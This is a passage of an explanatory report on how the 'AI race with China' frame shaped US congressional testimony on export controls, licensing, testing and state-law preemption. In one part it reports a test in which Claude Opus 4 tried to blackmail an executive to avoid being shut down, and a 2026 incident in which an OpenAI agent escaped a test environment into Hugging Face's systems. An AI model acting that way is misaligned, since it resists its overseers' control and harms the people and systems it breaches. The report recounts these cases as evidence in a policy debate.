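# The AI race with China in US congressional testimony

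## The hearings and the policy decisions at stake

Since 2023, witnesses before congressional committees have described artificial intelligence as a race between the United States and China, and have asked lawmakers to make sure the United States wins. This race frame consists of a rival, something to be won, and a remedy that follows from them. A member of Congress who accepts the frame judges each measure, such as a subsidy, a safety test or a limit on chip sales, by whether it speeds the country up or slows it down.

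A single sentence of testimony can include all three parts, the rival, the prize and the remedy. On July 25, 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that responsible supply-chain policies would give America "enough breathing room" to regulate its own companies strictly and still keep its "national lead" over adversaries, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The rival is the unnamed adversaries. The prize is the national lead, which the country already has and could lose. The remedy is to secure the supply chain (chipmaking equipment, chips, and the models stored on companies' servers) and then regulate strictly at home.

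Many executives who later described AI as a race with China named the same rival and the same prize but proposed a different response, calling for more spending, more energy and lighter regulation. People who agree that there is a race can still disagree about how to respond, and much of the dispute in the hearing records is about that choice.

### How a hearing works

The majority party chairs every committee. The chair picks the subject and the title and invites most of the witnesses, while the minority usually invites one or more. Witnesses file written testimony in advance, sometimes dozens of pages, and then summarize it aloud in about five minutes. Members then question them in turn, for five minutes each in the House. Senate committees set their own limits, and the Judiciary subcommittee that heard Amodei allowed seven minutes. Afterwards the record stays open and members can send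 written questions. Four senators sent them to Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, after he testified in May 2023.

Time limits shape what witnesses can usefully say. At the May hearing, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) records, Senator Lindsey Graham gave Altman one minute to explain how AI could change warfare. Altman replied that this was a tough question for one minute, so Graham asked the narrower question of whether a drone could select its own target. Altman said he thought "we shouldn't allow that" and, when pressed, agreed that it could be done. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. He interrupted an answer about governance to ask "Which rules?" and said "There you go" in response to a proposal for safety reviews like those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

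Under these conditions, a two-sentence argument that ends in a request does well, while one that needs several steps tends to get cut off. A hearing title such as "Winning the AI Race" also lets a witness who accepts the race go straight to a remedy, while a witness who doubts it has to use limited time to dispute the premise. The popularity of the race frame in spoken testimony is therefore weak evidence that witnesses found it the most accurate description, since they may have used it because it fits the format. Written testimony and written answers leave more room for qualifications.

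These are the main hearings for the dispute over the race:

| Date | Committee | Title | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 8, 2023 | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Opportunities | Alexandra Reeve Givens, Jason Matheny, Suresh Venkatasubramanian |
| May 16, 2023 | Senate Judiciary, privacy and technology subcommittee | Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Gary Marcus (New York University), Christina Montgomery (IBM) |
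| July 18, 2023 | House Armed Services, cyber subcommittee | Man and Machine: Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield | Alexandr Wang (Scale AI), Klon Kitchen, Haniyeh Mahmoudian |
| July 25, 2023 | Senate Judiciary, privacy and technology subcommittee | Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (Mila), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
| September 12, 2023 | Senate Judiciary, privacy and technology subcommittee | Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | William Dally (Nvidia), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University), Brad Smith (Microsoft) |
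| September 17, 2024 | Senate Judiciary, privacy and technology subcommittee | Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives | Helen Toner, William Saunders, David Evan Harris, Margaret Mitchell |
| April 9, 2025 | House Energy and Commerce | Converting Energy into Intelligence | Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang, Manish Bhatia, David Turk |
| May 8, 2025 | Senate Commerce | Winning the AI Race | Sam Altman, Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith |
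| June 25, 2025 | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Algorithms and Authoritarians | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Mark Beall (AI Policy Network), Thomas Mahnken |
| Week to December 4, 2026 | Series of hearings | | Jensen Huang (Nvidia) |

Congress held many hearings besides those in the table. Miller (2023) noted in *Transcript* that two Senate subcommittees took up AI on September 12, 2023 alone. But the titles in the table do shift, from oversight and rules in the Senate in 2023 to winning and leading in 2025. Democrats chaired Senate committees until January 2025, and Republicans have chaired them since.

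### The two Senate hearings of 2023

Safety testimony to Congress began with the Judiciary subcommittee's hearings of May 16 and July 25, 2023. ChatGPT had been released about half a year earlier. Senator Richard Durbin said in May that he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

Altman asked for the most demanding regulation of any company witness that day. He wanted a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and independent auditors would check the results. Senator Jon Ossoff asked what the threshold for requiring a license should be. Altman answered that the amount of computing power used in training would be the easiest threshold, but he preferred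 one based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

In his testimony, Altman mentioned China mainly as a complication for this plan. When Senator Peter Welch asked what dangers a new agency might bring, Altman said it could slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress" and could burden small companies, but he did not withdraw his request for licensing. He also told Graham that some controls had to have global effect, and he suggested to Durbin that America's hold over the chip supply chain could help it set standards that other countries would have to adopt.

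Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, proposed a safety review before any very wide release, an agency able to recall products, and more money for safety research. He said little about China itself. In his one remark on foreign rivals, he distinguished research from deployment, which people who describe AI as a race tend to treat as one. He agreed that the country must continue research to keep pace, but said it could hold back deployment to 100 million people or more. Christina Montgomery of IBM did not base any argument on China. She wanted rules for particular high-risk uses, with impact assessments and disclosure, and told Graham she did not think a new agency was needed.

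The senators talked about the race more than the witnesses did. Josh Hawley asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, answered that the world would not wait and that "we have adversaries that are moving ahead". He also said, however, that the hearing had not dealt with national security.

In July, Amodei made three recommendations: secure the supply chain, require new models to pass safety tests before release (including tests by outside parties and by government security experts), and fund the science of measurement so that the tests would be meaningful. He urged quick action because Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts suggested to him that AI might supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon within two or three years. He did not mind whether a new or existing agency ran the tests. When Hawley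 asked whether to restrict components made in China, Amodei said he knew little about that and worried more about American products ending up in the wrong hands. He agreed that Taiwan's large share of chip production was a danger and that production was moving to the United States too slowly.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, asked for licenses, independent audits, a ban on systems with unacceptable risks, and spending on safety to match spending on capabilities. He said countries should agree on basic safety rules, with China "as the first interlocutor", while the United States and its allies should develop defenses against rogue AI in secure laboratories and keep some of the research classified.

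Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supported licensing, outside testing and a national agency. He also proposed a mandatory off switch for systems that break into other computers or replicate themselves, and forced recall of any system that breaks the rules. He reasoned that the threat of recall would give companies a strong motive to understand their own products. He was the only witness at either hearing to assess China's strength in detail. Having met the main Chinese institutions a month earlier, he thought "we've slightly overstated the level of threat that they currently present". He said they were mostly building inferior copies of American systems and were strongest in surveillance tools such as face recognition, though they plainly intended to lead. His assessment dates from mid-2023 and reflects the view of one well-placed visitor.

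All three July witnesses wanted mandatory rules for the most dangerous systems, though they held quite different views of China. Later testimony dealt with three decisions that these hearings had covered only briefly.

### Chip export controls

Export controls are the part of the policy aimed directly at China. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, and it tightened the rules a year later. The department writes these rules under a 2018 law, so an administration can change them without a vote in Congress. The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened them. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, then let them resume that summer. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more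 powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the government. The following month the department replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

Members of Congress have tried to take some of this discretion away. A Hawley bill from January 2025 would prohibit AI imports from China and AI exports to it, and a House bill by Mark Green would direct the president to control exports of important technology. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed that neither had moved past introduction a year later. The GAIN AI Act got more attention. Hashim's *We're all behind The Curve* mentioned it as a possible way to make chipmakers put American buyers first. Senator Jim Banks revised it to let cloud companies move chips between countries more easily, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, but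 Congress left it out of the defense bill it passed in December 2025.

The controls are still based on Commerce Department rules and are still disputed. The chief executive of Nvidia, the company with the most at stake, appeared before hostile members of Congress in the first week of December 2026.

### Prior approval and mandatory testing

Prior approval means a developer must get government permission before it trains or releases a model, as Altman proposed in 2023. Mandatory testing is weaker, because a government can require test results without having the power to block a release. The federal testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Developers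 have given it access to models under voluntary agreements, and no statute lets it forbid a release.

Licensing lost support after 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts OpenAI's open advocacy of it with later federal hostility to state rules on the most capable models, known as frontier AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Trump officials had dismissed such risks for months, but Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a marked change among them after the announcement. The White House began deciding for itself who could use a dangerous model, and Hashim objected in *Government control of AI has begun* that it could not keep improvising. An executive order then set up early government access and evaluation, though these were still voluntary, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

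The pressure grew after an accident in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI accepted responsibility on July 21, and Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill for pre-deployment testing the same day, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders that companies set the limits of their own voluntary commitments, and asked for binding standards.

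By December 4, 2026 Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, with government power to block dangerous models. They differ in how much they demand:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which makes it the closest to Altman's 2023 proposal.
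- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

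Hashim and colleagues say the licensing in MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, prior approval already exists in practice, and Congress is deciding whether to put it into law. The administration is also acting on its own through a White House body called the SI Force, which has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

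### The state-law moratorium

A state-law moratorium would bar states from making or enforcing their own AI laws for a set period. Marcus described a problem this would address in May 2023, when he said that different rules in Missouri and California could force companies to train expensive models more than once. The state bills that alarmed developers two years later were milder than licensing. California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill would make large developers publish their safety and security protocols (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

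The House passed a ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of the president's budget bill. Senate rules limit what such a bill may contain, so the Commerce Committee made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* described at the time. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment to remove it. The amendment came from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had questioned the witnesses at both 2023 hearings.

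Supporters tried again with the annual defense bill and failed there too. In December 2025, President Trump directed the attorney general by executive order to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot itself repeal those laws. The *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) noted objections from officials of both parties, including California's Democratic attorney general and Florida's Republican governor.

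The next attempt paired the override with federal safety rules. In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock considered it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but still harmful on balance because it would displace so much state law. The two sponsors narrowed the override in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Policy Gradients, that version would override new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, but states would generally keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI.

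Trahan's later revision dropped even that. None of the three bills pending in December 2026 would override a stronger state law. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

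## The case that the United States must go faster to beat China

The executives who wanted the country to go faster did not all ask for the same thing. In July 2023 Alexandr Wang asked a House subcommittee for more military spending on AI and better use of military data. In April 2025 he and Eric Schmidt asked another House committee for government data and a great deal of electricity. A month later four executives told the Senate Commerce Committee much the same about electricity, and said that regulation could make the country lose its lead. Nearly all of them ran companies that stood to gain from what they asked for. They may still be right, but their interest matters when a claim is supported only by the witness's word.

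### Wang's military case, July 2023

Wang founded Scale AI, which labels and prepares the data that developers use to train models. The Cipher Brief put the company's value at more than $7 billion at the time. Wang told the subcommittee that its customers included the Army, the Air Force and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

In the official record, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), Wang argued that the country that fits a new technology into its forces fastest wins. His one good precedent was computer vision. American researchers invented the original techniques, but China then funded an industry to build facial recognition, deployed it across the country and used it to suppress the Uyghurs. By 2023 Chinese companies and universities dominated the international computer vision rankings. Wang had seen some of this on an investor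 trip four years earlier, and he feared that China would do the same with military AI. He concluded that "AI is China's Apollo Project", citing drone swarms, radar that can jam American sensors, and 79 large language models launched since 2020.

His plan, "AI overmatch", had five parts: more federal investment, a central store of military data, testing and evaluation, new "pathfinder" projects to develop AI for combat, and AI training for Defense Department staff. The data proposal was the most specific. Wang said the department generates more than 22 terabytes a day, most of which ends up overwritten or on hard drives in closets. He argued that commercial models learn from essentially no military data, so the department could gain an advantage that China would struggle to match by collecting and labeling its own. The argument is plausible, and it also describes what Scale AI sells. The company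 was building an evaluation platform for language models too, and ran an AI center in St. Louis that Wang offered as a model for the workforce.

Wang also supported safeguards. He called for risk-based testing as a standard part of military procurement, to ensure each system follows the department's ethical principles, and said he worried about deployment without proper guardrails. But when Representative Ro Khanna mentioned Elon Musk's view that AGI was five or six years away, Wang called the concept ill-defined and said predictions about its timing were often a distraction.

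### Checking Wang's figures

Two claims came out of this hearing, one that China was spending ten times as much as the United States and the other that it was spending three times as much. Khanna used the larger figure in his opening remarks and correctly said that it compared spending as a share of each country's military budget. The first two rows below give the numbers behind the tenfold figure, from Wang's written testimony. The third adds a category of American spending that Wang left out.

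| | Military AI spending per year | Military budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $1.6–2.7 billion | $178 billion | 0.9–1.5% |
| United States, as Wang counted it | $0.8–1.3 billion | $693 billion | 0.12–0.19% |
| United States, with unmanned and autonomous systems | $2.5–4.8 billion | $693 billion | 0.36–0.69% |

China's share is about eight times the Pentagon's by Wang's own numbers. He seems to have reached ten times by rounding, since he told the subcommittee that China spent 1 to 2 percent and the Pentagon 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

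Wang's omission of American spending on unmanned and autonomous systems matters more than his rounding. His source for Chinese spending, a study of 2020 procurement contracts by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counted contracts related to either AI or autonomy. For the American side, the study cited the $0.8–1.3 billion that Wang used and a further $1.7–3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research*. With that money included, the United States spends more in dollars, and China's share is only a little over twice as large. This comparison is also rough, because some of the extra American money presumably buys vehicles with little AI in them, and CSET calls its lower Chinese figure a floor. But CSET itself concluded that Chinese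 military investment in AI looked "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military", which is hard to recognize in Wang's account of the study.

The claim that China spends three times as much is weaker. Wang compared $14.75 billion for China with a US federal budget request of $5.5 billion, a ratio of about 2.7. His source for the Chinese figure, CGTN's *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023), reports a forecast by the market research firm IDC of spending in China's whole AI industry, not a government budget. According to IDC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Market Will Exceed US$26.7 Billion by 2026* (2022), the series tracks total IT investment in AI and ranks China second in the world, so a comparison of whole markets would put another country, presumably the United States, ahead of China.

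Wang cited the law firm Pillsbury's summary of President Biden's request for AI funding across federal agencies as the source for the American number. The government's own tally of AI research and development alone, published by the coordinating program NITRD, was smaller, at about $3.1 billion. Using that figure would raise the ratio to nearly five, but it would still compare a market with a government budget.

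Representative Richard McCormick noticed part of the problem and asked about private investment. Wang agreed that American companies were investing "an incredible sum", then said the threefold gap was in military uses, though it was about twofold by his own military figures.

People who repeated the comparison soon dropped its caveats. Representative Elissa Slotkin spoke of China investing three times as much as the United States, or even ten times, though the original comparison was between shares of budgets rather than amounts of money. TIME reported that China was spending three times more than the United States on developing AI tools, without mentioning that the American figure covered only government spending.

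China's military may well have given AI a larger share of its budget in 2020, and the complaint about wasted Pentagon data does not depend on Chinese spending. The Apollo comparison is weaker, because Apollo was a publicly funded government program with a single goal, while the largest number Wang offered for China includes ordinary commercial purchases.

### Energy and data, April 2025

Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and continued its work at a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project. He repeated the think tank's recommendations to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He also asked for federal investment in space infrastructure, a month after taking over the rocket company Relativity Space.

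"We are in a race, and we must win", Schmidt (2025) wrote in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*. His main argument was that electricity limits AI. Developers were already discussing data centers that would draw 1 to 5 gigawatts, or even 10, from a grid designed for another era, while China was quickly expanding its grid and power supply.

Schmidt connected this to AGI by predicting how AI will improve. In mathematics and programming, a system can check its own results without running physical experiments. It could therefore produce its own training data, learn from it and repeat the process, needing only electricity to keep going. If he is right, a country that is slow to build power plants will fall behind however good its researchers are. This argument is more interesting than the usual one about data centers needing power, but it probably understates the need for chips. In the same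 testimony, he estimated that the hardware for one of these large sites costs tens of billions of dollars.

Schmidt warned that China might achieve "a monopoly leadership position". But his written testimony does not make the stronger argument that the United States must reach superintelligence first because the first country to do so wins everything.

Schmidt believed in the race as firmly as any witness, but his remedy was mostly public spending and coordination, not deregulation. He wanted a White House technology council, ideally led by the vice president, along with new transmission lines, energy storage, a national fusion program and mandatory cybersecurity standards for the energy sector. In his view, China was "out-organizing us as a nation". He wrote that humans must stay in control, particularly of lethal systems, and that AGI would need robust governance and perhaps regulation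 based on liability in extreme cases. He also wanted to keep talking to China about shared dangers such as AI-enabled bioterrorism.

At the same hearing, Wang was gloomier than he had been in 2023, when he described American advantages in talent and chips and a potential one in data. In *Statement by Alexandr Wang*, Wang (2025) said that China now led on data, the United States led on computing power, and the two were level on algorithms, which made it "a neck-and-neck race". Some of the change is understandable, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled American investors a few months earlier with a model that rivaled leading American ones. The claim about data is harder to assess. Wang pointed to Chinese subsidies for data labeling and seven planned labeling centers, but the estimate that China spends billions a year on training data came from his own company, Scale AI, and he did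 not show how the company reached it. He also said that whoever wins on data will "almost certainly" win the race. By then Scale AI supplied data to Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and it had won a Pentagon contract to bring AI agents into military planning.

Wang therefore proposed a National AI Data Reserve, which would gather the government's data in one place, ready for training, for every agency to use. Each agency would also have to start at least one major program using AI agents within a year. The government would promote American AI in countries that had yet to choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

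Wang wanted a single federal AI standard in place of the states' rules, a review to find gaps in existing law, and rules for particular uses of AI. He argued that the government regulates hacking, not the laptops some people use for it. The analogy works for misuse, but less well for the unpredictable "emergent behavior" that Schmidt's testimony warned about, where the AI itself would be the problem. Wang did say that regulation should include proper guardrails and that AI "should always work for us, not the other way around".

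### "Winning the AI Race", May 2025

Regulation became the main issue a month later at the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, said the country could follow its own approach to the early internet or adopt "the command and control policies of Europe". In the 1990s Congress had deregulated telecommunications and put a moratorium on new internet taxes, and investment boomed, while Europe regulated. Cruz said the two economies were about the same size in 1993 and the American one was now more than 50 percent larger.

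This comparison is weak evidence about AI rules. Cruz himself credited the difference to both technology and the shale boom, and shale gas has nothing to do with internet regulation. The comparison also leaves out China, the country Cruz wanted to beat, which has AI rules of its own. In 2023 Wang counted those rules as an American advantage, because language models are hard to censor and Beijing requires them to respect socialist values.

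Cruz then asked each witness who was winning, and how close China was:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI said that American models were the best in the world. It was hard to say by how much, but "not a huge amount of time".
- Lisa Su of AMD, which designs AI chips, said America was ahead in chips. China was catching up because there are many ways to get results without the best hardware.
- Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, said America was ahead in infrastructure, but that getting permits and power for very large sites was its Achilles heel.
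- Brad Smith of Microsoft said the United States led a close race that would probably stay close.

All four witnesses agreed that the US lead was narrow, and the first three judged it mainly by the product they sell. Their requests also reflected their businesses. Altman, whose company was building a $500 billion data center project with partners, wanted infrastructure and freedom to train models. Intrator wanted faster permits. Altman admitted that he was "talking my book a little bit" when he argued that popular products would decide the outcome.

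Some of these requests came with good evidence. Smith said that Microsoft could usually get state and local permits for a data center in six to nine months, while a federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24 months. Congress could shorten that delay without settling the larger questions about AI.

### Altman on prior approval

The case against regulation was less specific. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to set up a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI, and Altman answered that it "would be disastrous". He argued that good models require computing power, algorithms and data, and that a country short of any one of them cannot compete. This is a reasonable objection to strict rules on training data or to slow construction, but it has little bearing on a safety review of a finished model.

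He later gave a more relevant example, saying that OpenAI often launches products without making them available in the European Union because the process before release there is long, so Europeans get them months late. This delay affects European customers, but OpenAI still has the model and can still develop the next one.

Su agreed with Altman's answer, and Smith warned against approval requirements, including those set by states. The companies do review models before release, though. Smith described a joint safety board through which Microsoft and OpenAI decide whether a model is safe to deploy, and Altman called outside testers "a critical part" of OpenAI's process. At the end of the hearing, Smith supported the federal government taking the lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews". The disagreement is over whether the government should be able to block a release, but Senator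 Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said that nobody on his side of the committee was proposing European-style approval.

Two years earlier, Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency. Lima-Strong (2025) observed in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* that the hearing marked a notable shift for him and some other industry leaders. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He wanted the industry to work out standards first and the government to adopt them afterwards. But when Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and that some policy was good. He said he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he had "learned more about how the world works."

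Altman had already mentioned the risk of helping China in 2023. By 2025 he gave it much more weight, but cited no particular rule or event that had changed his mind. OpenAI also had far more to lose. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, and the company was trying to finance data centers on an enormous scale.

### Adoption as the finish line

Smith defined winning differently. He said the "number one factor" was whose technology the rest of the world adopts. About 4 percent of people live in the United States and 18 percent in China, so 78 percent live elsewhere. Technology markets have network effects, meaning a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, so the first supplier is hard to displace. Smith's example was the Chinese company Huawei, which sold 5G equipment to much of the world before American alternatives arrived. Su described the same process, in which leading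 technology attracts users, users attract developers, and the developers' work extends the lead.

This led to a request on export controls. All four witnesses were pleased that the Trump administration planned to rescind a Biden administration rule capping chip sales to about 120 countries. Su accepted that national security required some controls but asked for simple ones, because countries that cannot easily buy American chips "will choose what is available". Smith wanted to drop the caps but keep security conditions, so that companies could sell even the most advanced chips to trusted data centers with protections against diversion to China. Su's and Smith's companies would both sell more under these policies, but that does not make their reasoning wrong.

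The argument seems strongest for chips and data centers, which are expensive to replace once a country has built around them. It is weaker for models. DeepSeek's app had briefly passed ChatGPT in downloads, which suggests users switch easily. Microsoft had also modified DeepSeek's open-weight model to remove what Smith called harmful side effects, so a customer can evidently adopt one layer of Chinese technology without the rest.

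The need for adoption abroad also complicates the case against rules. Smith said American companies had to win the world's trust. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked whether other countries would write their own standards if the United States had none. Smith agreed, citing privacy law. Congress never passed a national privacy law, and most large American companies now follow Europe's. "You must do something," Smith said, and he suggested a lightweight approach.

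Schatz told Altman that "we need to understand what we're racing for" and said the point was for American values to prevail internationally, beyond any commercial advantage. Altman and Smith mostly described winning as worldwide use of American products. Young tried to connect the two goals by suggesting that American models would carry American values on privacy, free speech and religion. Market share alone does not guarantee that, because it depends on how companies build and sell the models.

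### The argument step by step

Put together from the three hearings, the case for going faster runs as follows:

1. AI will decide much of the economic and military balance between countries.
2. China intends to lead, and its government would use a lead to strengthen repression at home and spread its technology and standards abroad.
3. The United States is ahead, but the race is close.
4. Staying ahead depends on how fast American companies can obtain power, chips, data and skilled people, improve their models, and sell them around the world.
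5. Regulation such as prior approval or differing state laws would slow them down enough to lose the race.
6. Congress should therefore spend more, speed up permits, ease exports to friendly countries and keep AI rules light.

A close race makes delay more harmful, but getting from step 3 to step 5 also requires evidence of how much delay a particular rule would cause. Much of step 6 does not depend on step 5. The Pentagon's data store, Schmidt's transmission lines and a faster wetlands permit all follow from the first four steps, and a senator could support all of them along with mandatory safety tests.

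To establish step 5, a witness would have to show that a rule delays American developers by more than their lead, after subtracting any delay that Chinese rules cause Chinese developers. What the rule delays also matters. A review before release holds up sales, but research and training can continue. If worldwide adoption decides the race, as Smith believes, losing a few months of sales could be serious. It would matter much less if the race depends on AI systems that improve themselves in the laboratory, as in Schmidt's account. The Senate witnesses relied mostly on the example of Europe, and none estimated how long an American review would take.

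## The case that safety helps the United States lead

The best-known safety witnesses of 2024 and 2025 agreed that the United States should stay ahead of China, but they disputed the claim that safety rules would make it lose its lead. Some also said that safety would help the country win.

### Toner on regulation and China

Helen Toner helped found CSET, the Georgetown research center, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the fear of losing to China is a much weaker argument against any regulation than it looks, though people often treat it as a "knock-down" one. She argued that China already regulates its own AI, that its economy faces difficulties, and that well-targeted rules need not slow American companies. She concluded that Chinese developers were "far from being poised to overtake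 the United States".

DeepSeek released its R1 model four months later, and Toner's next assessment was a little more cautious. In May 2025 she told a House subcommittee that China's AI sector was certainly competitive but would not overtake the American one and "run far away from us anytime soon" (House Judiciary Committee, *Protecting Our Edge*, 2025).

She based her case for regulation partly on her time at OpenAI, which she said had taught her that a company's internal safeguards are fragile when money is at stake. Some companies do only as much safety work as the launch date allows. She wanted developers to disclose their safety tests, risk management and serious incidents, and she wanted independent audits, which would be legally required for some systems. She also asked for whistleblower protection and clearer rules on who pays when AI causes harm.

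The House hearing was about trade secrets, a topic that suited critics of disclosure. In her written statement, published by CSET, Toner said the government has a national security interest in both protecting AI companies' secrets and monitoring what they build. She argued that these interests rarely conflict, because the secrets most worth protecting are the models, algorithms and training data, while the public mostly needs to know about test results, safety practices and the goals developers train models to pursue.

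John Villasenor, a professor at UCLA, gave an example where safety does conflict with US leadership. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, would have made some companies tell the government how they protect their model weights, which are a model's trained parameters. Villasenor said hackers would use a database of this information as a target list. Toner had suggested a way around this problem, in which independent auditors inspect sensitive material at the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement.

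Toner was less demanding about cooperation with the government. Representative Thomas Massie asked whether the existing voluntary programs, in which companies share information about threats and let officials test models, should become compulsory. "No, most likely not," she said.

### Clark at the Select Committee

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, went further in accepting the race. They testified on June 25, 2025 to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which Congress set up to deal with competition from the party. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, opened the hearing by saying "we are in a new Cold War" (hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

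Clark said that America could win the race to build powerful AI, and that winning was "necessary but not sufficient" because the country also had to get safety right. He had told Semafor, in *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025), that there was "a whole pile of other work" to do. He used "powerful AI" to mean something like a country of geniuses in a data center, which he thought companies could build by late 2026 or early 2027.

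Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, asked for three things:

- stronger export controls on advanced chips
- more federal capacity to test models, through CAISI, both for national security risks and for dangerous behavior by the models themselves
- faster adoption of AI by federal agencies, especially the intelligence services

Only the testing request is a safety measure, and it would not require companies to do anything. Anthropic already let CAISI test its models under a voluntary agreement, and Clark noted that the company kept full control over whether and when to release them. Anthropic also stood to gain from the third request, because it was selling a version of its Claude model to intelligence agencies.

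Clark's main evidence of danger was a test of his own company's product. Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4, then its most advanced model, to act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails implying that it would soon be shut down and replaced, and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. In some versions of the test, Claude tried to blackmail the executive to avoid the shutdown. Clark said models from every major developer did similar things in tests, but that the situation was extreme and nobody had yet seen such behavior in ordinary use.

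Clark concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". The experiment does not show that, because it found a fault in an American model, and similar tests found the same fault in the others. When Representative Neal Dunn asked whether to be worried, Clark gave as his reason for confidence that American companies look for such faults and publish them. Publishing a fault helps other people study it but doesn't fix it.

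### The DeepSeek refusal test

Clark had better evidence that Chinese developers were taking fewer precautions. Anthropic tested an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 on 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, all of which specialists had rated as concerning. The model refused to answer 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

The gap is large, though the test was small and a competitor ran it. The Claude models' results are less impressive when not compared with DeepSeek's. Anthropic expected a model to refuse at least half of such questions, and one of its own barely met that threshold. Representative Haley Stevens later wrote to Clark that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". Clark repeated the figures in his reply but did not correct her.

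The danger of a missing refusal also depends on how much the model knows. On a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the updated R1 scored about 22 out of 100, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. R1 beat the newest Claude models on the hardest questions of one other test, about turning biological agents into weapons. But Clark (2025) said in his written answers that September, *Questions for the Record*, that the R1 models could not do anything that created "materially new national security risks". The refusal test is therefore a warning about what happens if a more capable Chinese model comes out with the same weak safeguards.

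### Beall's two races

Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told the committee that the United States was in two races. One was a contest with China for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, which he called great power politics "played with new pieces". The other was the race toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems. He said the world could face a crisis if any nation built superintelligence now, particularly a hostile one, which implies that the United States would not win by building it first.

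His program was to "protect, promote, and prepare":

- *Protect* meant keeping American technology from China. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers had brought 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into the country in the previous year.
- *Promote* meant spreading American AI at home and abroad, including through "deregulation and acceleration".
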